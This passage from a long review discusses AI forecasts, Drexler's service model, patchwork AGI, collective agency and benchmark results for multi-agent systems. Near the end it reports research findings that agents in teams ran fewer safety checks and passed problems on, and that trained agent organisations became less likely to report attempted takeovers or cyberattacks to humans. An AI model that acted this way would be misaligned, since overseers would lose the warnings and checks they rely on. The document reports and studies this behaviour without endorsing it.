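Williams takes a middle position that he calls "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and rejects the idea that human abilities have some mysterious basis that machines could never copy. Like Thorstad, he thinks extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and the believers predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. He still wants societies to take seriously the possibility that the believers are right about everything. He thinks they are right about the direction, but that self-improvement may be slower, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and social change more gradual than they expect.

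This fits the evidence from business and science, where AI clearly helps but has not changed the overall pace much. The improbability of all the claims being true together should also count for less where there is direct evidence. Initial doubts about AI's progress in mathematics and programming should have mostly faded, because there is now a lot of evidence about it. Initial doubts about how fast superintelligence would change the world still matter a great deal, since there is almost no evidence on that question.

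Even the direction of AI's social effects may be harder to predict than Williams suggests, including for people who forecast the technology well. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author on *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about its social effects were not even directionally correct overall, which Kokotajlo has conceded.

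### Could AI bypass slow adopters?

The case for slow change assumes that adoption depends on people. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. To automate a job, a company could pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. If AI could run a business, nobody would have to persuade an old insurance company to reorganise, because a new company staffed by AI agents could undercut it.

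AI research is the clearest example of a field that can adopt AI quickly, because AI companies can use their own products. OpenAI's staff can use agents without waiting for hospitals or banks to change. Slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, except by reducing the revenue that funds the research.

Narayanan replies that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process. A year ago, many people expected software output to increase enormously once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but he says they release software only moderately faster and the benefits for users are unclear. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, while people keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to write down.

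So far the evidence supports Narayanan. Kapoor and colleagues asked agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. But deciding what to do between tasks is itself a skill, and theahura argues that nobody has explained why AI couldn't learn it. If agents' papers start passing review, the human bottleneck Narayanan describes will look much less permanent.

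In many industries, a company run entirely by AI would still need other people's cooperation. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and test in the laboratory, and six more to get through trials and approval. An AI that did the first part instantly would cut the total from ten years to six. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether simulations could replace some of the testing, which could shorten the remaining six years. In software or finance, a company run by AI would face fewer such delays, so change could come much faster there.

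Robots would remove the need for human manual labor, but they have to be built first. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. Their number would have to double six times to reach 300 million, which is still fewer than one for every ten workers in the world. This would take nearly fifty years at the 2024 growth rate, or six years if robots helped build more robots and their number doubled every year.

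## Is near-term AI better described as many coordinated agents?

Companies increasingly use AI as a workforce, and OpenAI's agents already work more hours than its research staff. This fits the view of researchers who expect general ability to come from many coordinated agents. Most forecasts of superintelligence, however, focus on when the best single model will overtake people.

### Drexler's services

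K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made this case at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), before language models became widely used. He argued that researchers pictured advanced AI as a mind pursuing goals because they had borrowed an idealised model of human decision-makers. He preferred to start from what AI does for people, such as translating a document or recognising an image. He called these jobs services, each of which does a limited task with limited resources.

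Services could reach superhuman levels, he argued, by automating research:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all of AI research.

The first step is an assumption, and anyone who doubts it can reject the conclusion. Drexler's more original point is that this process needs no general agent. AI research consists of many jobs, such as working out what a client wants, suggesting designs, testing a system and monitoring it after release, and a different service can do each one. AI technology as a whole then improves itself, though no individual program does. Once developing new services is a service too, the collection can grow until it covers nearly every task. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services" and considers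 it a form of general intelligence.

Translation shows why he thought such services could be both very capable and fairly safe. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its job is still to turn one text into another. A company that optimised it for quality and efficiency would have no reason to make it plan for the future.

Drexler claimed that people would gain little from building a self-improving general agent, because services would already provide everything it could do. He didn't claim that nobody could build one.

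### What language models changed

Drexler's report came out shortly before OpenAI announced GPT-2. He has since acknowledged that he imagined specialised systems for specialised services, whereas one language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He accepts that this weakens his argument that a general agent would be harder to build than a set of services, but still thinks his overall picture fits, because companies adapt general models to particular roles. His more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity".

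The essay *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that general models make a bigger difference than that, and illustrates this with hypothetical costs. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, automating a hundred tasks costs $100 trillion, so companies would begin with the most profitable ones and reach the rest much later. If instead a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all hundred cost only about $1.1 trillion.

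Automation could therefore arrive in one large wave, even if millions of separate agents do the work. General models are also so expensive to build that only a few companies can supply the best ones. Most agents would then be built on a handful of models and could share the same flaws.

### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adapts Drexler's idea to a world of AI agents. Its "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that AGI may first appear as a network of agents, none of which is general on its own. Whether this happens depends on what the agents can do, how easily they can communicate and what it costs to use them together.

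The agents need complementary skills. They can differ in their tools, training and scaffolding (the software that guides a model through a task). Scaffolding that makes an agent better at legal work may make it worse at other things. An agent that can't do a task well passes it to a better-suited agent or splits it into parts.

Agents also need a shared way to communicate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol is a standard for connecting agents to each other. Connecting 50 agents to 200 tools without a standard could require 10,000 separate pieces of software, one for each pair, while a standard reduces that to 250, one for each agent and each tool. Tomašev and colleagues think such protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

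The remaining factor is transaction costs, which are the costs of finding an agent, explaining the task to it and checking the result. If a specialist agent is $2 cheaper than a company's own general agent but takes $3 worth of effort to hire, the company won't hire it. High transaction costs would keep the network sparse and delay patchwork AGI. If standards cut these costs to nearly nothing, the network could grow very quickly. Tomašev and colleagues note that electricity and information technology at first lowered measured productivity while companies reorganised. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption.

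A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Skills could accumulate gradually, or a much better program for assigning tasks could suddenly make existing agents far more useful. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether networks routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. A network that hired people for work it couldn't do, such as an electrician to repair its servers, would still qualify in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

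Their argument partly relied on most models having time horizons below three hours on software tasks, but newer models have far surpassed that. The more one model can do, the less need there is for a patchwork of agents to make up for its weaknesses.

Their economic argument has held up better. Suppose the best model costs $1 per job, a small one costs 5 cents, and the small one is good enough for 90% of jobs. Sending each job to the cheapest suitable model brings the average cost down to 14.5 cents. Companies would have a reason to mix models even if one of them could do everything.

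### Has intelligence always been social?

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that the idea of one enormous mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong", because intelligence has always grown through social organisation. Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy that his accounts helped to run.

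In earlier research, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that even single reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, simulate debates between different perspectives, which question and correct one another. Nobody had trained the models to do this. Rewarding models only for correct answers made these debates more common, and deliberately encouraging the debates made the models more accurate on hard problems.

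The history is a good reason to expect organisation to matter, but it doesn't justify "almost certainly". People couldn't enlarge or redesign their brains, so for thousands of years organising better was one of the few ways they could become collectively smarter. AI developers can improve both the individual model and the group. Individual ability also limits what a group can do, which is why chimpanzees, who also live in groups, couldn't run a grain office however they were organised.

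The debates inside models only weakly support the idea that AI's future lies in groups of agents. If one model can play every part in a discussion, developers may be able to get some of the benefits of a group without building one.

The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that groups are preferable because members who think differently search more widely. For decades, for example, most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept pursuing the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right. Singer and Garzino Demo also argue that a group can combine cautious and adventurous members, whereas one researcher finds it hard to be both.

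This advantage depends on differences between the agents. Suppose each of ten agents has a 30% chance of solving a problem, and someone can recognise a correct solution. If the agents succeed or fail independently, at least one succeeds 97% of the time. If all ten make the same mistakes, the group succeeds 30% of the time, the same as a single agent.

### How a multi-agent system does a job

A typical multi-agent system has four parts:

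- A coordinator is a model that receives the job, divides it up and combines the results.
- Sub-agents are models that each receive one part of the job, with their own instructions and their own context.
- Tools let the agents search the web, read files or run programs.
- Shared memory, often just a folder of files, lets agents use one another's work without having to read everything the others have read.

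Tomašev and colleagues describe a system that writes a financial report. With a shared folder added, a report on a chain of shops might go like this:

1. The coordinator writes instructions for three sub-agents.
2. A search agent finds recent news and the company's official filings, and saves them in the folder.
3. A document agent reads the filings and puts each year's revenue and profit into a table.
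4. An analysis agent writes a program that calculates trends from the table, and compares them with the news.
5. The coordinator turns the results into a report.

Separate agents save context space and time. The document agent may read a thousand pages and return a one-page table, which leaves the coordinator's context free for the rest of the job. The system can also run several document agents at once. If there are five years of filings and each year takes ten minutes to read, five agents can finish in ten minutes instead of fifty.

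The same design can hide mistakes. If the document agent reads thousands of dollars as millions, the analysis agent will correctly calculate trends from the wrong numbers. The coordinator sees only the table and the analysis, so it may not notice the error unless it or another agent checks the table against the filings.

### Are the agents really narrow?

Tomašev and colleagues say the system can do financial analysis although none of its agents can do it alone. That is true of the system they describe, but perhaps only because of how the designer distributed the tools. If the search agent could also read documents and run code, a current model in that role could probably do the whole analysis.

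An agent can have a narrow job without having narrow abilities. Swapping two agents' instructions and tools is a simple way to tell the difference. Two copies of the same model would work as well as before, because only their labels would change, whereas an accountant and a lawyer who swapped jobs would both do badly.

Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in today's AI groups is "often superficial". It usually comes from giving a general model different instructions, or from general agents dividing up the work among themselves, so the gains often come from working in parallel. Calling such a system "many agents, each with limits" is misleading if "limits" means limits on ability. The phrase describes how the work is organised, which can change in seconds.

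Some AI systems will probably still be specialised, mainly because smaller models are cheaper to run. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* contrasts translation with running a company. A company could shrink a translation model until it was good at little else, but an AI chief executive would benefit from being as general as possible, so using a narrower model would lose the company more than it saved.

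Even if the agents were truly narrow, it isn't obvious whether enough of them would add up to general intelligence. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that they would not, because intelligence means doing "more with less". A physicist can use the inverse square law to understand gravity, electricity and sound, while a collection of calculators needs a different calculator for each.

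In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that this standard would exclude most human thinking. In one experiment, people were asked how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. They had already read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads, but without a hint only 3 of 15 found the corresponding solution of aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Experts are often narrow too. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a picture, and experienced accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law. Kilov concludes that if human expertise counts as intelligence, an "archipelago" of millions of specialised modules could count as general intelligence.

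Kilov argues persuasively that experts are narrow, but people can also become experts in something new. A radiologist can learn to cook or retrain as a lawyer. A fixed collection of modules would fail at any job that nobody had built a module for. Drexler's version avoids this problem because it includes a service that develops new services, though that service might have to be quite general.

### Could one general agent do better?

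Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he expected general agents to outcompete systems of services eventually, for several reasons:

- Many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his essay, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he wrote. He didn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them.
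- People use mostly the same mental abilities for different tasks. If AI services also need similar abilities, it would be more efficient to put those abilities in one system.
- Combining services to do unfamiliar work requires a broad understanding of the world, so the service that coordinates the others may have to be a general agent.

He has turned out to be largely right about shared abilities, since the same language models often both write code and summarise contracts. The models that coordinate other agents today are typically general too. As he pointed out, some tasks can't be divided, and this still limits what a group of agents can do, though shared notes help.

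A better single model could also do work that now takes several agents. A developer might once have used one agent to plan a program, another to write it and a third to look for errors. A good reasoning model can do all three in turn, without losing information in handoffs between agents.

But however intelligent each copy of a model is, several copies can still finish work that can be divided faster than one. Suppose 80% of a job can be divided into equal parts, while the other 20% has to happen in sequence. Ten copies would finish in 28% of the time that one copy needs, ignoring the time they spend coordinating. Better models are therefore likely to reduce the need for specialists before they reduce the need for many agents. The most likely near-term arrangement is many copies of a few general models, with cheaper models doing routine work.

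### When a group acts as one agent

Drexler argued that a system of services need not behave like one agent with a single goal, even if each service is highly intelligent. Ngo thought competition could push such a system toward becoming a single agent anyway. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has little reason to keep one. The company's AI services could then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

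Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a formal test of whether a group acts as one agent. It does if treating it as a single rational decision-maker with a goal correctly predicts its behaviour, including how it responds to changes. The test uses a detailed model that includes every member, a simple model that replaces the group with one agent, and a rule for translating from the detailed model to the simple one. The simple model is valid if, for every change *y* that the rule covers:

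translation of (the group's outcome after *y*) = the single agent's outcome after (translation of *y*)

Where chance plays a role, the two sides must have the same probabilities.

A common design for learning programs, called actor-critic, passes this test. The actor chooses whichever action the critic rates most highly, and the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. Suppose action A earns 10 points and action B earns 5. The critic learns this and the actor chooses A. If someone swaps the rewards, the critic changes its predictions and the actor switches to B. A single agent that wanted points would do the same, so the pair acts as an agent with the goal of earning points, though neither part has that goal.

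Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution but suffered from the world's total, and each country voted on how much to pollute. They then changed citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed nothing had changed.

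| How each country decides | Error when treating countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences truthfully and the country maximises their total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The excellent result in the first row was guaranteed, because adding up the citizens' preferences gives a country preference of the same form. The median vote is a better test because it had no such guarantee, yet the country still behaved nearly like one agent. The random dictator is the most surprising case, because whoever takes charge acts rationally, but the country has no stable goal when a different person may decide each time. The random choice also makes pollution hard to predict by any method, so a lack of collective agency only partly explains the poor score.

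Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't be agents in any interesting sense. Roughly, this holds if every member follows a rule that stays the same however the rest of the system changes, and the simple model keeps all the information the group acts on. That would rule out treating a set of simple programs that never adapt as an agent. But the result offers little reassurance about agents that change their strategy when their incentives change, as useful agents often do.

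The paper discusses groups of language-model agents but doesn't test any. In principle, a company could change what it rewards and see whether its agents' combined behaviour shifts as it would if the group had a single goal. The result might differ between two systems built from the same model, because it depends on how the agents make decisions together. Counting the agents is therefore a poor way to tell whether a system has one goal or many.

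### Agent groups as a route to superintelligence

The multi-agent view is compatible with superintelligence. Drexler expected AI services to reach superintelligent levels but disagreed that this required one all-purpose agent. Genewein and colleagues list four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up present methods, finding a new kind of algorithm, recursive self-improvement, and groups of agents. Progress on one route can speed up the others. For example, better models make groups of agents more capable, and a group of agents doing AI research can design better models.

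Their strict test for superintelligence suits this route because it requires AI to outperform a large group of experts. If 20,000 AI agents each worked as well as an expert and ten times as fast, they would do as much work in one year as 20,000 experts do in ten, even if no agent were smarter than a person. To pass the test, they would also have to coordinate at least as well as the experts and avoid waiting years for experimental results.

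Groups of AI agents may coordinate more easily than groups of people. People can read and listen to only so much, which is why large organisations have layers of managers. If each manager supervises seven people, an organisation of 10,000 needs five layers below the person at the top. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could communicate directly with every worker. But if 10,000 agents each sent a 500-word report, the chief executive would have to read five million words per round, so an AI organisation might still use some middle managers to summarise the reports.

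Groups of agents could also improve themselves through what Genewein and colleagues call cooperative self-improvement. Specialisation saves resources, which can be used to run more agents, and a larger group has room for more kinds of specialist. Genewein and colleagues compare this with human history, since Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. The comparison is limited because Einstein couldn't do two jobs at once, while an AI company can run another copy of its model.

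This route starts from agents that have each reached AGI, whereas patchwork AGI starts from agents that each lack some of the necessary skills. Evidence that specialists can make up for one another's missing skills would support the patchwork hypothesis, but it wouldn't show that a group of general agents can go far beyond its members. To do that, the agents would have to produce ideas together that none would reach alone. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far copies of the same model can do this. If they can't, adding copies would mostly make the group faster, and a problem that one copy could never solve might stay unsolved however many copies worked on it.

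## How well do groups of AI agents work together?

To count as collectively intelligent, a group has to do better than its best member would alone. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this criterion from research on human groups. Beating the average member isn't enough, because the best member already does that alone.

The criterion is generous to AI, since ten agents use about ten times as much computing power as one. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) sets out a fairer comparison, giving the same budget either to one agent, which can then reason for longer, or to many agents. Another useful comparison is between a group and the same number of agents working separately, with only their best answer kept. If the group does no better, its members gain nothing by talking to each other.

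### Two million agents on a social network

Li and colleagues tested whether collective intelligence appears by itself on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. The researchers used agents posing as ordinary members to post 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Of these posts, 98.4% got no comments, and 0.19% got a correct answer. On their own, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that many MoltBook agents run on, answered 7.0% and 15.7% of the questions correctly.

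Only 35 questions drew comments, and commenters got four right. GPT-5.2 got five of the same 35 right in one run and three in another, so the sample is too small to show that discussion made the agents worse. In an easier task, the researchers scattered the facts of a school maths problem across several comments. Of 103 such posts, 93 got no reply from other agents, but 11 of the 12 replies that attempted a solution were correct.

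The agents could evidently combine information, but mostly didn't. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers told the single models to answer and nobody told the MoltBook agents to. The experiment is good evidence that putting millions of agents in one place doesn't make them collectively intelligent, but weak evidence about how well groups work together when assigned a task.

In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) examined why discussion on MoltBook breaks down. They found that 93.5% of 2.36 million posts got no reply. A few very active agents dominated the remaining threads, while the others rarely answered one another. The researchers also scored each thread by how equally active its members were on the platform, with 1 meaning perfect equality. MoltBook threads averaged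 0.41, compared with 0.69 for face-to-face conversations at a conference.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the way agents are connected, rather than their intelligence, holds agent societies back. Their experiments don't establish this. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how a habit spreads, not how well agents solve problems. In a simulation where 5% of 100 agents started with the habit, it spread to about 91% of them when they met in pairs, but to less than 2% when they met in threes. This follows largely from the simulation's rules, because an agent in a group of three could pick up the habit only if both of the others already had it. When the researchers replaced the simulated agents with 22 real language models, adoption ranged from almost none to almost all under identical conditions, so the choice of model clearly mattered.

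### Work that splits and work that doesn't

Organised groups do much better, at least on some tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. The others had a coordinator, discussion among equals, or both. The table shows the average single-agent score on each benchmark, and how much higher or lower the best and worst kinds of group scored.

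| Task | Single agent | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all tasks, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results depended on whether the work could be divided. One agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news about it, and neither has to wait for the other. Building an object in Minecraft takes a few steps that must be done in order. When a group of three tried it, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and the third did the only necessary work.

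Groups also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in performance. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and its contemporaries. If the pattern holds for newer models, groups will help on fewer existing tasks as models improve, though better models will also bring harder tasks within reach.

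The study only partly equalized computing budgets. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same maximum total number of reasoning rounds, but they estimate that groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. The losses are therefore more convincing than the gains, because extra computing power may explain part of the 81% gain in finance but can't explain why groups did so badly in Minecraft.

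Agents sometimes also have to divide the work because no single agent has all the information. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) studied this with a puzzle that has 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards. Four small models each saw four cards and wrote down the clues. A fixed rule checked each note against its card, and the valid notes went into a shared table for a final model to read. An 8-billion-parameter model with this arrangement scored 58 percentage points higher than a 70-billion-parameter model without it, using the same number of calls. When three small models saw only two cards each, accuracy fell from 100% to 26%.

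Han's larger model couldn't infer clues it never received, so better organisation fixed a problem that more intelligence couldn't. The advantage disappeared when a model was strong enough to do the organising itself. In three other tests, such rules added nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reached the same conclusions from the raw records. The tasks are mostly artificial, and Han matched the number of calls rather than tokens, so the 58 points are weak evidence of how much organisation would help in an ordinary office.

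### Ten teams of ten

Suppose a company can afford to run 100 agents for 12 hours. It could have them work separately, as one team or in several small teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these three options using a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, on tasks such as speeding up programs for graphics chips and writing formal proofs. A program scored every attempt, and only the best score counted.

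In tests by Wang and colleagues, ten teams of ten AI agents beat 100 agents working separately on 10 of 12 tasks, and scored 27% higher on average. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. The largest gain came in turning a difficult mathematical proof into code that a computer can check, where separate agents rarely made progress. The best of the 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100 on that task, and the best team scored 55.

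Some statistics explain why small teams do well. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, then

expected best of *N* attempts = *μ* + *σ* × *a*

where *a* depends only on *N*. It is 0 for one attempt, about 1.5 for ten and about 2.5 for 100. On one machine-learning task, separate agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92. Working together raises the average by more than the company loses by having fewer attempts to choose from. A single team of 100 is only one attempt, so it has to rely on its average alone.

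That average stopped rising as teams grew. On all four tasks, teams of 100 did worse than teams of 64. Members of a team copy each other's successes. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team but can leave everyone in a large one improving the same idea. The software may also have contributed, because the forum's index showed agents in the largest teams only the newest and unread posts. The comparison also rests on at most five runs for each of the larger team sizes.

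The teams had no roles and no manager. When Wang and colleagues added a manager that assigned the work and stopped the other agents from talking to each other, the teams did worse than separate agents on all three tasks shown. Workers had to wait for the manager and learned of one another's discoveries only through it. Managers aren't always harmful, since Kim and colleagues got their best result in finance from groups with a coordinator. They are probably most useful when a group has to combine different pieces of work into one report, and least useful when all the agents are searching for the same thing.

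All of this depends on having an automatic scorer to pick out the best team.

### One agent with the whole team's budget

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct equal-budget test. The researchers trained a language model to work as an organisation of copies of itself. One copy, the chief executive, hires up to eight others as specialists, who share files and a message board. The researchers compared this organisation with a single agent that had to keep working until it had produced as many tokens as the whole organisation. They also tested eight agents that never communicated, with another copy of the model choosing the best answer.

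| Test | One agent | One agent with the team's token budget | Eight separate agents | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21% | 33% | 25% | 37% |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 51% | 56% | 50% | 57% |
| Finding obscure facts (BrowseComp) | 19% | 21% | 36% | 28% |
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 24% | 39% | 35% | 39% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48% | 43% | 49% | 42% |

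The team easily passes the older criterion on most of these tests, since its members are all copies of the same model and it beats a single copy. On the 11 benchmarks where the team beat a single agent, that agent achieved about four fifths of the same gain when given the team's token budget. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the team scored less than one percentage point higher than the eight separate agents.

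The team's clear advantage is speed. It took about a third as long as the single agent with the same budget, such as 48 minutes instead of 132 for an olympiad problem. (Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from logs, assuming every agent writes 50 tokens a second.) The team was also nearly twice as fast as the separate agents, because each of them had to do the whole task and the selector then read all eight attempts.

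Even the small remaining advantage may be overstated, because the single agent may not have made the best use of its extra budget. Whenever it tried to submit an answer early, the software simply prompted it to keep improving. But longer sessions don't always help much. On the machine-learning task that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent's average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 when its session grew from six hours to 12. Two agents working together for six hours cost the same as one agent working for 12, and averaged over five points more than one agent did in six hours.

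It also seems that models have to learn to work together. Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same organisation without this training, and the models did worse than they had alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

### From eight agents to ten thousand

Adding agents can keep improving results well beyond the size of a normal team, if the job has enough separate parts. *Agensh* (2026) describes agents that had six hours to recreate existing programs from scratch. A single agent's code passed 19% of the tests on average, while 8 agents reached 21%, 32 reached 27% and 128 reached 29%. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, one agent reached 34%, 128 reached 51% and 1,024 reached 55%.

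These gains are real, but it took 128 times as many agents to raise the average score by about half, and nobody gave a single agent 128 times as long for comparison. In a different set of software projects, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents used the fewest tokens each in groups of around eight, and more in larger groups as coordination took up more of the work.

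A group also gains less from extra agents when its members make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small trial to estimate how many members of a group contribute independent evidence. By the standard formula for averaging correlated measurements, if the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.3, ten agents provide only as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones. A hundred provide as much as 3.3, which is about the limit for a group of any size.

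*AIRA_2* (2026) offers a formula for how the performance of AI research agents depends on their number *N* and the time *t* they have:

score = 100 × *g* / (*g* + 1), where *g* = *α* × log(*γt* + 1) × log(*βN* + 1)

The constants *α*, *β* and *γ* come from fitting the formula to experiments. Because of the logarithms, each doubling of agents or time eventually adds about the same amount to *g*, and the score then rises more and more slowly towards 100. The formula is useful for deciding how to spend a budget, but it can't show whether a large group can solve what a single agent never could, because under the formula enough agents or enough time will always bring the score close to 100.

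The largest published case is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the proof. The effort on that problem took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

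OpenAI's result doesn't show that 10,000 agents organised themselves, because its staff did some of the coordinating. They told some groups to look for a proof and others for a disproof, moved agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, and used another AI system to pass the best ideas between groups. The result also doesn't show that the agents were cleverer together than one agent with the same budget, because OpenAI didn't report how a smaller group or a single agent would have done.

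But at 50 tokens a second, that one agent would need about 82 years to write 130 billion tokens. An equal-budget test shows whether a group thinks better than an individual, without counting the time each takes. A group that thinks only as well as one agent, but thousands of times faster, may be worth far more to a company that wants an answer this week.

### Debates inside a single model

The theory that intelligence is always social is based partly on the internal debates of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Agüera y Arcas, Evans and three co-authors studied these debates in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026). Evans and colleagues conclude from the study that these models don't improve simply by "thinking longer".

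The voices in such a debate share everything the model knows and has written so far, so none of them can miss or misunderstand what another has said. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how groups of separate agents work together, but they may help explain why a single agent with a large budget does nearly as well as the team in *Avalon-M1*.

### When everyone leaves the problem to someone else

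A team of AI agents can do good work and still behave worse than its members would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that agents in teams act less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks, and traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams made fewer checks and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and criticism from other agents didn't reliably fix this, but putting one agent in charge of safety helped, as did having the coordinator publish safety requirements for the whole team.

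Agents can also work together poorly when they are loyal to different users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) simulated four situations in which people share a resource. The group as a whole did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served them all.

Zarov and colleagues found a related weakness in the organisations they trained. As training went on, agents became less likely to tell humans about an attempted takeover or cyberattack, although they almost always refused to do anything harmful themselves. None joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of those asked to sign a falsified safety report refused. The researchers suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they haven't tested this. Diffusion of responsibility might also contribute, since each agent has to refuse for itself but can leave reporting to others.

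### Specialists or copies?

Most of the measured gains come from parallel work by similar agents. Each team in *Avalon-M1* and in the experiments by Wang and colleagues consisted of copies of one model, so the agents differed only in their instructions and in what they had read or tried. They benefited from working on more things at once, sharing discoveries and checking each other's work.

Copies of a model can still divide up the roles, even though any of them could do any of the jobs. As Zarov and colleagues trained their model, the share of agents hired to review or check work rose from 13% to 26%. In software projects, the share of plans that gave each agent its own component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent wrote most of the program and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%.

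Adding agents is therefore most likely to help with research that draws on many separate sources, large programs made of many parts, and searches in which a computer can recognise a good solution. It is likely to hinder tasks in which each step depends on the one before, as in Minecraft, and small, closely connected changes to a program.

The patchwork hypothesis also requires that a group of agents with different abilities can do what none of them could do alone, even with unlimited time. Han's puzzle is the closest example, but its workers lacked information rather than ability, and a single capable model with all 16 cards might have solved it alone. A proper test would compare a group of models trained for different fields with the best general model, giving both the same budget.

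## What do forecasters expect, and how accurate have they been?

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their dates for superhuman AI earlier, some by years. Most of their dates now fall between 2027 and 2040, much earlier than the dates AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Over the past 18 months, people who predicted AI's test scores and revenue mostly guessed too low, which is a good reason not to dismiss the early dates. But a test score is much easier to forecast than superintelligence, and many of the new dates depend on the same evidence.

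### Who expects what

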